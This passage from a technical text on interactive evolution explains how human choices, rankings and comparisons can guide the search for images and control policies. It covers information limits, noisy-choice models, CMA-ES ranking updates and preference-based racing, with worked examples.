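The difference matters when a weight changes. Kumar and colleagues varied single weights in the original and got a skull with a wider mouth or one that winked. Changing one weight in the apple network swung the stem around the top of the fruit. In the trained copies, similar changes smeared the image or broke its symmetry. The researchers call the orderly structure a unified factored representation and the disorderly one a fractured entangled representation. The contrast persisted when they used a more common type of neuron in the trained networks, and when they changed weights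 in random combinations instead of one at a time.

The proposed explanation is the order in which features appeared. In the Skull's ancestry, symmetry emerged between generations 20 and 36, long before anything looked like a skull, and every descendant inherited it. People like symmetrical things and tend to keep them. Gradient descent optimized directly for the finished image, and nothing in that process favored establishing symmetry first.

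If that is right, it matters for interactive evolution, because mutation changes a network's weights and the network's structure determines how those changes affect its children. A user looking at 15 images can choose between them if they show variations such as a wider jaw, a wink and a narrower skull, but has almost no choice if 14 of them are smears. Similarly, a walking robot would be easier to breed if different weights affected its stride and its balance. This is an extrapolation, since the networks in this study draw pictures and do not control anything.

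The study also does not show that human choice produced the orderly structure, because the bred and trained networks differed in the algorithm and in whether the network grew from a small one, as well as in who or what did the selecting. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that NEAT's role is unclear. In the re-evolution experiment, NEAT pursued fixed targets without human users and produced bloated networks, which they take as a hint that the fixed target contributes more to the disorder than gradient descent does. They examined only three pictures and judged the changes by eye, although they published every weight sweep for others to check. Their suggestion that large language models have the same internal disorder is a hypothesis.

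In a partial reply, *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime*, Do, Shah and colleagues (2026) argue that gradient descent can find some of this order if the network has the right depth and connections. They measure the order by changing each weight slightly and asking a vision-language model whether the picture still shows the same object. The score is the share of weights for which it does.

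| Network | Skull | Butterfly | Apple |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bred on Picbreeder | 0.63 | 0.86 | 0.57 |
| Gradient descent, best version by Do and colleagues | 0.18 | 0.28 | 0.24 |
| Gradient descent with standard pruning methods | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The best version from Do and colleagues repeatedly removes neurons that duplicate others in the same layer, then retrains the rest. The layout of the network evidently accounts for part of the difference Kumar and colleagues found, but most of the gap remains, at least as measured by a machine judge that Do and colleagues call imperfect.

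Earle and colleagues rebuilt Picbreeder with vision-language models in place of the users. Sakana AI's *The AI Picbreeder Experiment*, a summary of the work, reports that a skull bred in this way also changed smoothly when its network was disturbed. One skull is weak evidence, but it suggests that branching and gradual growth can produce orderly networks without human taste. People had a clearer effect on where the search went. The models kept returning to similar images and made smaller leaps than people had, although giving them a range of personalities narrowed the gap in variety.

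### Asking people what counts as different

Novelty search can only look for new behaviour if somebody has defined the distance between two behaviours. In a maze, this can be the distance between the places where the robot stops. There is no equally obvious measure for styles of walking or driving.

Quality-diversity algorithms face the same difficulty. They look for the best candidate of each kind instead of a single winner. The best known, MAP-Elites, sorts candidates into a grid. For the motorway driver, one axis could be speed and the other the gap to the vehicle ahead, and each cell would keep the highest-scoring policy with that combination. The designer has to choose the axes, and a poor choice fills the grid with policies that a passenger could not tell apart.

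Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Quality Diversity through Human Feedback*, learn the axes from judgements of similarity. An evaluator sees a reference candidate and two others, and says which of the two is more like the reference. The program places every candidate at a point z on a plane and adjusts the placement to agree with the answers. If the evaluator says that candidate 1 is more like 2 than like 3, the penalty is

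max(0, m + D(z₁, z₂) − D(z₁, z₃)),

where D is the distance between two points and m is a safety margin. With a margin of 1 and distances of 2.0 and 2.5, the penalty is 0.5. It falls to zero once candidate 3 is at least one unit further from candidate 1 than candidate 2 is. The two coordinates of the plane then serve as the axes of the grid. The program updates them four times during a search, because early candidates are mostly poor and differ in ways that later stop mattering.

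Two of the three tasks involved control. One was to find ways for a ten-joint robot arm to reach as many places as possible while keeping its joint angles similar. The other was to evolve networks that drove a robot to different parts of a maze. Ding and colleagues scored every method on a grid of true positions by adding up the quality of the best solution in each cell. They calculated separate totals for everything found during the search and for what remained in the method's own grid at the end.

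| How the method got its axes | Arm, whole search | Arm, final grid | Maze, whole search | Maze, final grid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automatically, without judgements (best of four versions) | 53.0 | 18.3 | 40.0 | 22.9 |
| From judgements collected before the search | 54.5 | 31.8 | 35.6 | 23.7 |
| From judgements collected during the search | 72.5 | 56.4 | 42.0 | 22.5 |
| From the true positions | 74.8 | 74.8 | 42.7 | 42.7 |

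Over the whole search, the learned axes did nearly as well as the true ones, but they were less useful for choosing what to keep. In the maze, their final grid scored slightly lower than the grid built from judgements collected beforehand, and about half as high as the grid with the true axes.

A program, rather than a person, made all the judgements in these two tasks. It answered 1,000 questions for the arm and 200 for the maze by checking which true positions were closer together. The results show that the method can recover a simple measure from answers that follow it, but not that people watching an arm would answer that way, since some might look at where the hand ends up and others at the shape of the arm. Flipping 20% of the arm answers at random lowered the whole-search score from 72.5 to 62.6. This is encouraging, but the errors would not be random if people attended to different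 things.

The third task, producing varied images from a text prompt with the image generator Stable Diffusion, was the first to use human data. A model called DreamSim, trained on people's similarity judgements, answered the 10,000 questions in place of people. Ding and colleagues then showed the results for 100 prompts to 50 people each, next to the best-matching images from an equal number of random attempts. People rated the new method's images more varied in about 67% of answers, against 25% for the random attempts, and preferred them in 58%, against 32%. For the prompt about an astronaut riding a horse on Mars, however, most people saw more variety in the new method's images, but more than half preferred the random ones.

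*Diversity from Human Feedback*, a parallel project from the same year (2023), also learns a description of behaviour from people's answers and combines it with MAP-Elites. It reports final solutions that were more diverse by human standards than those found with descriptions learned from the data alone.

Ding and colleagues' method uses people's judgements only to determine which candidates are different, and still uses a formula to determine which are good. Woolley and Stanley did roughly the opposite: users chose the good robots, and a formula was used to identify new ones. A designer could combine the two by using the learned distance in the sparseness formula. The *Novelty* button would then search for robots that seem different to the user, who would still choose which to breed.

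## How much a choice tells the algorithm

When a user picks one Mario from nine, the program receives only her choice among the nine. We can use information theory to calculate how much information that choice can carry, and from that, how much of a policy her choices could determine in a session, however well the program used them.

### Counting the possible answers

A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. Since b bits can distinguish 2ᵇ possibilities, a pick from n options carries at most log₂(n) bits, where log₂(n) is the power to which 2 must be raised to give n. The maximum is 2 bits for the four motorway clips, 3.2 for the nine Marios and 3.9 for the 15 images on Picbreeder. A full ranking of three clips has 3 × 2 × 1 = 6 possible results, so it carries at most 2.6 bits.

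These figures are upper limits, which a pick reaches only if every answer was equally likely beforehand. If two of the four cars end up in a ditch, she will predictably avoid them, so her choice carries at most one bit.

Suppose the best value of each policy parameter could lie anywhere in its range, and the program has to find the right tenth of that range. Picking one possibility in ten takes log₂(10) ≈ 3.32 bits. With d parameters there are 10ᵈ combinations, and the program needs about 3.32d bits. The motorway policy had two parameters and so 100 combinations, but three choices from four clips can produce only 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 different records. Even a user who never made a mistake could not always have identified the right combination.

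Specifying the program's 32 parameters takes 106.3 bits. Each pick from 15 options provides 3.9 bits, so the user would need to make at least 28 choices without an error, which is more than the 10 to 20 generations of a typical session. Specifying Mario's 90 weights would take 95 picks from nine options.

Teytaud and Gelly (2006), in *General lower bounds for evolutionary algorithms*, turned this counting argument into a theorem. They assume that the best candidate could be anywhere and that each round gives the algorithm one of K possible answers. How it uses them doesn't matter, so the result covers mutation, crossover and archives of old candidates alike. If N is the number of targets the search has to tell apart and it must succeed with probability 1 − δ, the number of rounds is at least

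[log(N) + log(1 − δ)] / log(K).

A search that is allowed to fail half the time needs only one bit less information. The theorem also limits how fast a search can approach its target. With d parameters, each choice among K options can shrink the remaining error by a factor of at most K^(1/d). A choice among 15 options could cut the error by about three quarters with two parameters, but by only about 8% with 32.

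Larger panels don't help much, because doubling the number of clips adds just one bit. Here is the minimum for the policy with 32 parameters:

| Clips per panel | Choices needed | Clips watched |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 107 | 214 |
| 3 | 68 | 204 |
| 4 | 54 | 216 |
| 9 | 34 | 306 |
| 15 | 28 | 420 |
| 30 | 22 | 660 |

A user who can take in 15 still images at a glance should have the large panel, since it requires the fewest decisions. If she has to watch each candidate separately as a 20-second clip, showing three at a time is the most efficient, at least by this count.

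### Why people succeed with fewer choices

Many different networks make Mario collect coins or kill enemies, so users in Sørensen and colleagues' study did not need particular values for all 90 weights. They bred distinctive Marios without making 95 perfect choices.

Teytaud and Gelly also cover this case. If a share v of all possible policies would satisfy the user, the search needs about log₂(1/v) bits, regardless of the number of parameters. If one policy in a thousand is good enough, the search needs about 10 bits, which the user can supply in three picks, each from 15 candidates. If only one in a million is good enough, it needs about 20 bits, or six such picks.

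No real program would find a satisfactory policy in three panels, because it would have to design every panel so that each possible answer ruled out fourteen fifteenths of the remaining policies. A program that showed 15 random policies at a time would need about 67 panels on average. Interactive evolution should usually fall between the two, because mutations of a promising parent are more likely to be satisfactory than random policies, but choosing among them rules out far fewer policies than choosing from an ideal panel would.

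Automated search between choices also helps. In Woolley and Stanley's hard maze, users made about 32 choices per run. Picking one robot from 12 and pressing one of three buttons conveys at most 5.2 bits, or about 165 bits over the run (somewhat more when users picked several robots). But the program also recorded where each of some 7,500 robots stopped, without needing the user. The bound therefore applies only to information that the user alone can provide. A simulator can measure whether a car stays in its lane, so it is wasteful to ask the user to judge that when she could be choosing between two cars that both do.

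### When two candidates look alike

So far the user has made no mistakes. A choice model allows for them by giving the probability that a person picks each option. In the best-known one, the Luce choice rule, every option has a strength s, a positive number, and the probability of picking option i from n is

P(i) = sᵢ / (s₁ + s₂ + … + sₙ).

An option with strength 3 beats an option with strength 1 three times out of four. For two options, this is also the Bradley–Terry model. People often write it in terms of values, where an option's value u is the natural logarithm of its strength:

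P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(u_A − u_B)).

The formula depends only on the gap between the values. *Gibbs Sampling with People* (Harrison et al., 2020) explains it by supposing that the person judges each option with a random error and picks whichever seems better at that moment. If the errors follow an extreme value distribution, her choices follow the formula exactly. The more her judgement fluctuates, the smaller any given difference becomes on the scale of values.

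Suppose the program has no idea which of two clips she will like better, but knows how large the gap is. Her answer then carries this much information:

| Gap in value | Chance that she picks the better one | Information in her answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 62% | 0.04 bits |
| 1 | 73% | 0.16 bits |
| 2 | 88% | 0.47 bits |
| 3 | 95% | 0.72 bits |

At a gap of 0.5, the program needs about 23 answers to gain one bit. For small gaps, the information per answer is proportional to the square of the gap, so halving the gap cuts the information to a quarter.

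A pick from a large panel can also carry much less information than the maximum. Suppose one Mario in nine is better than the other eight by a gap of 2, and the other eight are equally good. By the Luce rule, the user picks the best one only 48% of the time, because each of the other eight has some chance of being picked. Her pick then carries 0.6 bits instead of 3.2. A choice between two clips with the same gap carries nearly 0.5 bits.

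Small mutations produce children that resemble each other, so choosing between them gives the algorithm little information. Large mutations make each choice more informative, but most of the children will be worse than their parent. The extra information may be part of the reason Sims found high mutation rates useful.

*Markov Chain Monte Carlo with People* (Sanborn and Griffiths) cites experiments in which the rule fitted people's choices well when they compared two things on a single property. Some people choose the better option more reliably than the rule predicts. Raising every strength to a power γ greater than 1 corrects for this, but people also depart from the rule in ways that no value of γ can correct.

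### Searching by comparisons alone

Mistakes in the answers affect how fast a search can improve, as well as how much information each answer provides. In *Query Complexity of Derivative-Free Optimization*, Jamieson, Nowak and Recht (2012) worked out these rates of improvement for an algorithm that can only query which of two candidates is better. They mention fitting glasses and hearing aids, where the optician or audiologist asks "better or worse?"

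Jamieson and colleagues prove their theorems for an easy class of problem. The user's dissatisfaction can be pictured as a landscape over the n parameters, with the best policy at the lowest point. They assume that this landscape is a smooth bowl that curves upwards everywhere, neither too gently nor too sharply. It has a single lowest point and no dead ends, so it is much easier to search than the mazes. A more general method would have to handle bowls too, so the limits they prove also hold for harder problems, but their algorithm may not perform as well on those problems as it does on a bowl.

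They assume that an answer is correct with a probability of at least

1/2 + min(δ₀, μ × gap^(κ−1)),

where the gap is the difference in dissatisfaction, μ and δ₀ are constants, and κ describes how reliability depends on the gap. If κ = 1, the person does better than guessing by the same margin however similar the candidates are. If κ = 2, her advantage over guessing shrinks in proportion to the gap. The second case includes a classic psychological model by Louis Thurstone, in which errors of judgement follow a bell curve. The Bradley–Terry model behaves in the same way when gaps are small.

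Leaving out constants and minor factors, the average error after T comparisons compares as follows:

| Reliability of answers | No algorithm can beat | Their algorithm achieves |
|---|---|---|
| The same for every pair (κ = 1) | e^(−T/n) | e^(−√(T/n)) |
| Falls as candidates become similar (κ = 2) | √(n/T) | n × √(n/T) |

In the first row, the best possible algorithm needs a fixed number of extra questions for each tenfold cut in the error. In the second, each tenfold cut multiplies the total number of questions by a hundred. In that case, if 20 comparisons brought a policy's error down to a certain level, cutting it to a tenth of that level would take 2,000 in total.

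The second row is the safer guide when people make the comparisons. *First-Order Information from Noisy Comparison Oracles* (2026) traces the constant-reliability assumption to earlier work on noisy comparisons in computer science. *Noisy Pairwise-Comparison Random Search for Smooth Nonconvex Optimization* (2026) calls the assumption potentially optimistic, because comparisons are most ambiguous near ties.

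The algorithm chooses one parameter at random and holds the others fixed. For the motorway driver, it might keep the gap at 60 metres and compare different speeds until it has found a range that contains the best one. Further comparisons repeatedly halve that range, with about two questions per halving if the answers are always right. The algorithm then moves on to another randomly chosen parameter.

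When the person's answers can be wrong, the algorithm repeats each question until the result is known with high confidence. If it compared only two speeds and they were equally good, it might never stop, so it tests several equally spaced speeds. On a bowl-shaped objective, three such speeds cannot all be equally good, and at least one pair differs enough for the person to tell.

With a gap of 0.5, a majority vote needs about 43 answers to be right 95% of the time. *Near-Optimal Smooth Convex Optimization with a Comparison Oracle* (2026) gives the general relationship. If each answer is right with probability p, the number of repetitions grows as 1/(p − 1/2)², so halving a person's advantage over guessing quadruples the number of repetitions. The calculation also assumes that errors are independent across repetitions, but a person who sees the same two clips again may remember her earlier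 answer or repeat the same mistake, such as overlooking a lorry.

The slow progress is due to noise rather than the crudeness of the question. Jamieson and colleagues prove that asking for noisy scores instead leads to the same √(n/T) limit. *Evolution Strategies with Additive Noise* finds a similar limit for a wide family of evolutionary algorithms that use noisy scores and no large mutations. Their error falls no faster than one over the square root of the number of evaluations.

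These theorems don't predict how long a session should take, because the constants depend on the person and the task. They do suggest that a person's time is better spent on early choices between very different policies, which can bring quick progress, than on late choices between nearly identical ones, which bring hardly any. Once a user starts to hesitate over every panel, she has probably got most of what selection can give her, unless the program can offer something new.

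A program can also make better use of the answers it has. *Function-free Optimization via Comparison Oracles* (2026) describes a method that tracks the set of directions in which an improvement might still lie and narrows that set with each comparison.

### A chain of choices does not settle on the best

Suppose a program repeatedly has people choose the better of the current policy and one altered copy, and keeps the winner. If people follow the Luce rule, the program won't settle permanently on the best policy.

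Suppose policy A has strength 3 and policy B has strength 1. When A is the current policy, the user switches to B one time in four, and when B is current, she switches to A three times in four. Over a long series of choices, A is the current policy about 75% of the time and B about 25%. The program keeps returning to B because she occasionally chooses it by mistake.

With more policies, the effect can be large. Suppose one excellent policy has strength 10, 90 mediocre ones have strength 1 each, and the program is equally likely to propose any policy other than the current one. Although the user prefers the excellent policy to any rival by ten to one, it is the current policy only 10% of the time, because it has 10 of the total strength of 100.

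Sanborn and Griffiths noticed that this procedure is identical to Markov chain Monte Carlo, a standard method for drawing samples from a distribution that statisticians cannot calculate directly. A computer proposes a random change to the current sample and accepts it with a certain probability. One established formula for that probability, the Barker rule, has the same form as the Luce rule for two options. A person can therefore decide whether to accept each change in the computer's place, provided that a change from x to y is as likely to be proposed as a change from y to x. In the long run, the chain visits each option in proportion to its strength.

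They used this to study what people imagine when they think of a category. In the main experiment, they trained people to tell farmed fish from ocean fish by height. The heights of the farmed fish followed a bell curve with an average of either 3.66 cm or 4.72 cm and a narrow or wide spread, depending on the participant. They then showed participants pairs of fish and asked which one came from the farm. Each person's answers drove three chains, which began with a small, a medium and a large fish.

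The chains reproduced the averages well, but the spread was too wide. Chains typically took about 20 choices to cross for the first time, which is a lot for a single parameter. Sanborn and Griffiths treated this crossing as the sign that the chains had moved away from their starting points. They excluded ten of the 50 participants, eight of them because their chains never crossed, so the results describe people for whom the method worked.

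The question about fish heights had a right answer and did not concern preferences. *Uncovering mental representations with Markov chain Monte Carlo* (Sanborn, Griffiths and Shiffrin, 2009) lists the values behind people's choices among the things psychologists want to uncover, and the mathematics works for any strengths. But a chain of choices between driving policies may not behave as neatly as one about fish.

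The result depends heavily on how consistent the person is. If her choices follow the rule with γ = 3, the excellent policy's strength becomes 10³ = 1,000, while the mediocre ones stay at 1. The chain then has the excellent policy 92% of the time, and if she were perfectly consistent, it would never leave that policy after reaching it.

The last policy of a session is an unreliable guide to what the user prefers, because it may just be the product of a recent mistaken choice. A program can save earlier favourites and let the user compare them at the end. It can also average her later choices. Sanborn and Griffiths did something like this with stick figures that had nine parameters. For one participant, the averages over the chains for giraffes, horses, cats and dogs looked like those animals. Averaging is riskier for policies, because if the user likes one robot that passes an obstacle on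 the left and another that passes it on the right, their average may drive into the obstacle.

Harrison et al. point out the method's other weakness: a choice between two options yields little information, and small steps make exploration slow. Asking a question whose answer gives more information might help.

### Picking, ranking or rating

Someone who has watched nine clips could say much more about them than which one she liked best:

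| Question about nine clips | Possible answers | Most information it can carry |
|---|---|---|
| Which is the best? | 9 | 3.2 bits |
| Which four are the best? | 126 | 7.0 bits |
| Which would you keep, if any? | 512 | 9.0 bits |
| What is their order from best to worst? | 362,880 | 18.5 bits |
| How good is each, from 1 to 5? | 1,953,125 | 20.9 bits |

When a user picks only her favourite clip, the algorithm loses some of the information from the comparisons she made to choose it. To find the best of nine, she compares each new clip with her favourite so far, which takes eight comparisons, but her answer carries only 3.2 bits. A full ranking takes at least 19 comparisons in the worst case and provides up to 18.5 bits, almost one bit per comparison.

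Teytaud and Gelly draw the same distinction for evolutionary algorithms. Selecting a subset of candidates gives at most one bit per candidate, whereas the information per candidate in a full ranking grows with the size of the batch. They prove that an algorithm using the full ranking can therefore need fewer candidates than any that uses selection alone. Their proofs rely on fitness functions built for the purpose, and they describe the most dramatic case as of purely theoretical interest.

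Ratings can give the algorithm more information than any other type of feedback in the table, but only if a 4 means the same thing throughout. Someone who gives the first decent car a 4 may later see a better one and wish she had saved the score for it. Comparisons avoid this problem because she sees both candidates together.

Ou, Mayer and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Opinion Measurement Interfaces for Human-in-the-Loop Optimization*, compared such questions in an experiment with 360 people recruited online. Half adjusted the colours of photographs, which had five parameters, and half adjusted a program that summarised news articles, which had four. Each person used one of six formats, with 30 people per format and task:

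- rate one candidate with a slider;
- choose between two, with the option of calling it a tie;
- rate several candidates with a slider each;
- rank several without ties;
- rank several with ties allowed;
- place several on a scale from "terrible" to "excellent", which records their order and how far apart they are.

After at least four rounds with preset candidates, an optimiser fitted a statistical model to people's answers and proposed new candidates. People could then stop when they were satisfied, up to a limit of 20 rounds.

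People needed more rounds when they rated one candidate at a time than when they chose between two or used several sliders. Choosing between two took the least time per round. Ranking several took longer per round, but no longer per candidate on the news task. However, Ou and colleagues found that asking about more candidates at once did not significantly improve the optimisation. Evidently, some of the extra information a ranking could carry did not reach the optimiser, or the optimiser could not use it.

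They recommend the last format, the scale with distances. The photograph results support this recommendation, since people using the scale gave higher ratings than those using sliders, and the model inferred higher values from their answers than from the choices and plain rankings. On the news task, the paper's text claims an advantage for the scale over the choice between two, but its table shows a significant difference in the opposite direction. It is also doubtful whether values inferred from different kinds of answer are comparable, so a higher inferred value need not mean a better picture.

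The finding about ties is more useful for breeding policies. On the news task, people who had to rank without ties ticked "I don't know" more often than those who could declare two candidates equal. A forced choice between two indistinguishable cars is little better than a coin toss, and the program cannot distinguish it from a firm preference. A "no difference" button would at least separate such answers from real preferences.

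Ou and colleagues did not test the usual task in interactive evolution, picking a favourite from a large panel. Their only picking format had two options. Their 2022 study also used still images and text, and a statistical optimiser instead of mutation. With moving clips, a full ranking of nine would probably be too much to ask after every generation. Ranking three or four clips, with ties allowed, seems a sensible compromise. A strict ranking of four carries up to 4.6 bits, more than a pick from 15, and the user has only four clips to watch.

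## Turning rankings into better policies

A ranking of four clips gives more information than a single pick, but a program that breeds only from the winner discards the extra information. The Covariance Matrix Adaptation Evolution Strategy (CMA-ES) uses the order of several candidates to decide where to search next. Engineers mostly run it with automatic scores, but it needs only the order, which a person can also provide.

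CMA-ES stores a mean and a covariance matrix instead of a parent in the usual sense. The mean is the centre of a region of policies, and the covariance matrix records how widely each parameter varies and which parameters tend to vary together. CMA-ES draws new candidates at random from a bell-shaped distribution with that centre and shape. With two parameters, the draws form a round or elliptical cloud, dense in the middle and thin at the edges.

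### One update with numbers

*Improving through Interaction* (Dennler, Shi and colleagues, 2025) describes a program that samples candidates in each round and gets a ranking of them. It then moves the mean towards the preferred ones and reshapes the covariance so that the next candidates spread further in directions that look promising.

Take the motorway driver again, with speed and gap both rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. The mean starts at (0.50, 0.50), which is 105 km/h and 50 metres. Each parameter has a standard deviation of 0.2, or 10 km/h and 16 metres, and the two vary independently. The program draws four policies, and the user ranks their clips:

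| Clip | Speed | Gap | Step from the mean (speed, gap) | Her rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95 km/h | 66 m | −0.20, +0.20 | 2 |
| B | 100 km/h | 74 m | −0.10, +0.30 | 1 |
| C | 110 km/h | 58 m | +0.10, +0.10 | 3 |
| D | 120 km/h | 34 m | +0.30, −0.20 | 4 |

The program keeps the better half and gives each rank a fixed weight, here 0.7 for first place and 0.3 for second. The new mean is the weighted average of B and A:

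0.7 × (0.40, 0.80) + 0.3 × (0.30, 0.70) = (0.37, 0.77).

This is a car that drives at 98.5 km/h and keeps a gap of 71.6 metres. Nobody has watched that car yet.

The covariance matrix has three separate entries in two dimensions: the variance of the speed, the variance of the gap, and the covariance between them. The program works out what the two winning steps suggest for each:

- speed: 0.7 × 0.10² + 0.3 × 0.20² = 0.019
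- gap: 0.7 × 0.30² + 0.3 × 0.20² = 0.075
- both together: 0.7 × (−0.10 × 0.30) + 0.3 × (−0.20 × 0.20) = −0.033

It then blends these with the old values of 0.04, 0.04 and 0. If the old values count for 60% and the new ones for 40%, the results are 0.0316, 0.0540 and −0.0132. (A real program would usually change the matrix more slowly.) The standard deviation of the speed falls from 10 to 8.9 km/h, and the gap's rises from 16 to 18.6 metres. The negative covariance means that slower cars in the next round will tend to keep longer gaps. It arises because both of the user's favourites were slower than the mean and kept longer gaps, though she never mentioned a connection.

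The steps start from the old mean. If they started from the new mean, B's step would be (+0.03, +0.03) and A's would be (−0.07, −0.07). A covariance based on those steps would shrink the cloud almost to nothing and pair longer gaps with higher speeds, although the search had just made progress by pairing longer gaps with lower speeds.

The full algorithm also keeps a running record, called the evolution path, of how the mean has moved. When the mean keeps moving the same way, the program stretches the cloud in that direction and takes larger steps, much like the momentum Sims suggested. When successive moves cancel out, it takes smaller steps.

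### Why the order is enough

The update depends on how the user ranked the clips, not on how much better B was than A. Ratings of 9, 8, 3 and 1 would have given the same new mean and covariance as ratings of 5.0, 4.9, 4.8 and 0. The algorithm also never directly compares clips from different rounds, so her standards can drift during the session without doing harm.

In this example she doesn't need a full ranking, because swapping C and D would change nothing. Naming the best and second best of four gives 12 possible answers, or 3.6 bits, compared with 4.6 bits for a full ranking and 2 bits for a single pick.

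The covariance matrix takes a lot of data to learn, though. It has three separate entries for two parameters, 10 for four and 528 for 32. Thirty rankings of four clips carry at most 138 bits, which can't determine 528 numbers. In a short session with many parameters, most of the improvement has to come from moving the mean.

### Races between policies

So far she has ranked clips, but CMA-ES needs a ranking of policies. The two rankings can differ if traffic or sensor noise varies from run to run, since a poor policy may do well in one clip by chance. She can correct for this by comparing several rollouts of each policy, but it is hard to know when to stop.

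Busa-Fekete, Szörényi and colleagues (2014), in *Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, adapted a technique called racing to answer this. A racing algorithm samples each candidate only until it is clear enough whether to select or reject it. Earlier versions compared policies by their average reward. Busa-Fekete and colleagues noticed that the evolution strategy used only the resulting order, so they replaced the rewards with comparisons between pairs of rollouts.

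In their definition, policy X beats policy Y if a random rollout of X is more likely to be preferred to a random rollout of Y than the other way round. The program estimates this by taking n rollouts of each and working out the share s of pairs that X wins, counting a pair that cannot be ranked as half a win. With probability at least 1 − δ, the true share lies within

s ± √(ln(2/δ) / 2n).

Suppose X wins 70% of the pairs. With 20 rollouts of each policy and δ = 0.05, the margin is 0.30, so X's true share of wins could be as low as 40% and the race continues. With 50 rollouts of each, the margin is 0.19, so the lower limit is just above 50% and X has beaten Y.

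Fifty rollouts from each of two policies make 2,500 pairs. A program can compare them all in an instant, but a person would need days. Busa-Fekete and colleagues point out that using every pair does not make the estimate converge faster than averaging n independent comparisons, where n is the number of rollouts per policy. A person could therefore judge 50 separate pairs and get the same guarantee.

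A race between many policies needs wider margins, because the program checks many pairs many times and any of those checks could go wrong. The 2 in the formula becomes 2K²N, where K is the number of policies and N is the largest number of rollouts allowed for each. For 10 policies, 300 rollouts and δ = 0.05, the margin after all 300 rollouts is 0.15, so winning 60% of comparisons with a rival would not be enough to show that a policy is better.

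The researchers first tested the race on random numbers instead of policies. The task was to find the best five of ten sources, and they ran 1,000 races at each of ten levels of difficulty. Each race took roughly 1,000 to 3,000 samples. The plain form of the algorithm needed fewer samples than a race on average values and was at least as accurate in most cases. But this is still far more samples than a person could judge. Even if each sample needed only one 10-second judgement, 1,000 samples would take nearly three hours for a single generation.

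In the second test, CMA-ES evolved policies for cancer treatment. Each month the policy set a simulated patient's drug dose based on tumour size and toxicity in the body. A higher dose shrank the tumour but made the patient sicker. An earlier study had scored such treatments with a formula that gave −60 for a death and smaller amounts for other changes, but these numbers are hard to justify. The preference rule avoided them by ranking any patient who survived above any who died. Between two survivors, it ranked one higher if their worst toxicity and final tumour size were both no greater than the other's. It treated all other pairs as impossible to rank.

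Each method could simulate up to 10,000 treatments, and the researchers repeated the training 100 times. No other method produced a policy that was better on both tumour size and toxicity. With settings that made the disease less deadly, the two methods that used preferences kept more patients alive than any other method. Yet they scored no better on the reward formula than a policy that chose doses at random, so anyone judging by the formula would have rejected them.

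A rule made all these comparisons, without human judges, and it left many pairs unranked. If 80% of patients die, both patients die in at least 64% of pairs, and in those pairs the rule ranks neither patient above the other. A doctor could probably rank some of them, for example by how long each patient lived.

### When preferences go round in a circle

There may be no best policy for a race to find, even if the judge is perfectly consistent. Suppose each of three driving policies produces one of three equally likely rides, depending on the traffic. The judge can rank all nine rides from 1 (worst) to 9 (best) and never contradicts herself.

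| Policy | Its three possible rides |
|---|---|
| X | 2, 4, 9 |
| Y | 1, 6, 8 |
| Z | 3, 5, 7 |

X wins five of the nine possible pairings of its rides with Y's, because its 9 beats all three of Y's rides and its 2 and 4 each beat Y's 1. Y also beats Z in five of nine pairings, and Z beats X in five of nine. The three therefore form a cycle, like the NERO teams that formed cycles in the tournament. More rollouts would only confirm the cycle with greater confidence.

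The same problem arises in elections, and Busa-Fekete and colleagues borrow a solution from voting theory called the Smith set. This is the smallest group of candidates in which every member beats everyone outside the group. If a fourth policy, W, loses to the other three, the Smith set is X, Y and Z. If a single policy beats all the others, it is the only member of the set.

The racing algorithm ranks policies by how many rivals each one beats. X, Y and Z each beat two (W and one of the other two), and W beats none. This count always puts members of the Smith set above all other policies. The researchers prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the race returns the whole Smith set if it fits in the number of places to fill, and otherwise returns only members of the set. With two places, it would return two of X, Y and Z. The proof assumes that no two policies are evenly matched and that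 the limit on rollouts is high enough.

The guarantee covers one generation, and the researchers do not prove that repeated generations lead to any particular result. A cycle is also a problem for CMA-ES. X, Y and Z have the same count, so any order among them is arbitrary, but with weights of 0.7 and 0.3, the first has more than twice as much influence on the mean as the second. The count also depends on which policies are compared, so replacing one weak policy with another can change where the others rank.

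One solution is to have the program pick a policy at random before each run. The researchers prove that, under fairly mild conditions, there is a mixture of policies that no policy beats. Here the mixture is X, Y and Z with equal probability, which wins exactly half its comparisons against each of the three. The result is more useful in theory than in practice, since few passengers would want a car that changes its driving style at random before each trip.

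The example also shows why it may not be worth resolving close comparisons. All three policies have an average rank of 5, and each wins or loses by only five to four. Busa-Fekete and colleagues suspect that near-certainty is unnecessary in any case, because later generations can correct a poor selection. A human judge would probably achieve more by making a few rough comparisons in each of ten generations than by thoroughly ranking one generation.

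### Showing options that look different

Many of the candidates that CMA-ES generates lie close to the mean and so resemble each other. This makes a human judge's rankings less reliable, a problem that automatic scores don't have.

An alternative is to choose the panel whose ranking would reveal most about the user's preferences. Dennler and colleagues describe how this *information gain* method works when a few numbers, called features, summarise each behaviour. They model how much the user likes a behaviour as a weighted sum of its features, so learning her preferences means learning the weights. The method picks behaviours that are far apart but have equal predicted scores under the current estimate of the weights, and her ranking then shows which of them she prefers.

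A drawback of this is that, as the estimate improves, behaviours that tie on the estimate also nearly tie on her real preference, and at a mediocre level. The estimate of what she wants may be almost exactly right while the program still shows her clips that are no better than at the start.

Dennler and colleagues' method, CMA-ES-IG, combines the two ideas. It draws many samples from the CMA-ES distribution, sorts them into one cluster for each place on the panel, and shows the centre of each cluster. Suppose the samples included cars with gaps of 60, 62, 63, 70, 71, 73, 82, 84 and 86 metres. Plain CMA-ES might show her 62, 63 and 71, whereas the cluster centres are about 62, 71 and 84. She gets three cars she can tell apart, all from the region the search currently favours.

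Her ranking then updates the mean and covariance, as before, along with the program's estimate of her weights. To update that estimate, the program treats her ranking as a series of choices that each follow the Luce rule. She picks the best clip in the panel, then the best of those that remain, and so on. If three clips have strengths of 3, 2 and 1, the chance that she ranks them in that order is 3/6 × 2/3, or one in three.

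Dennler and colleagues simulated 100 users, each of whom ranked four options 30 times. They measured the alignment between the estimated weights and the true ones, where 1 means the two point in the same direction and 0 means they are unrelated. The figures are averages over all 30 rankings, so learning early raises a method's score.

| Features | Information gain | CMA-ES | CMA-ES-IG |
|---|---|---|---|
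| 4 | .928 | .908 | .882 |
| 8 | .849 | .847 | .810 |
| 16 | .606 | .692 | .718 |
| 32 | .374 | .457 | .517 |

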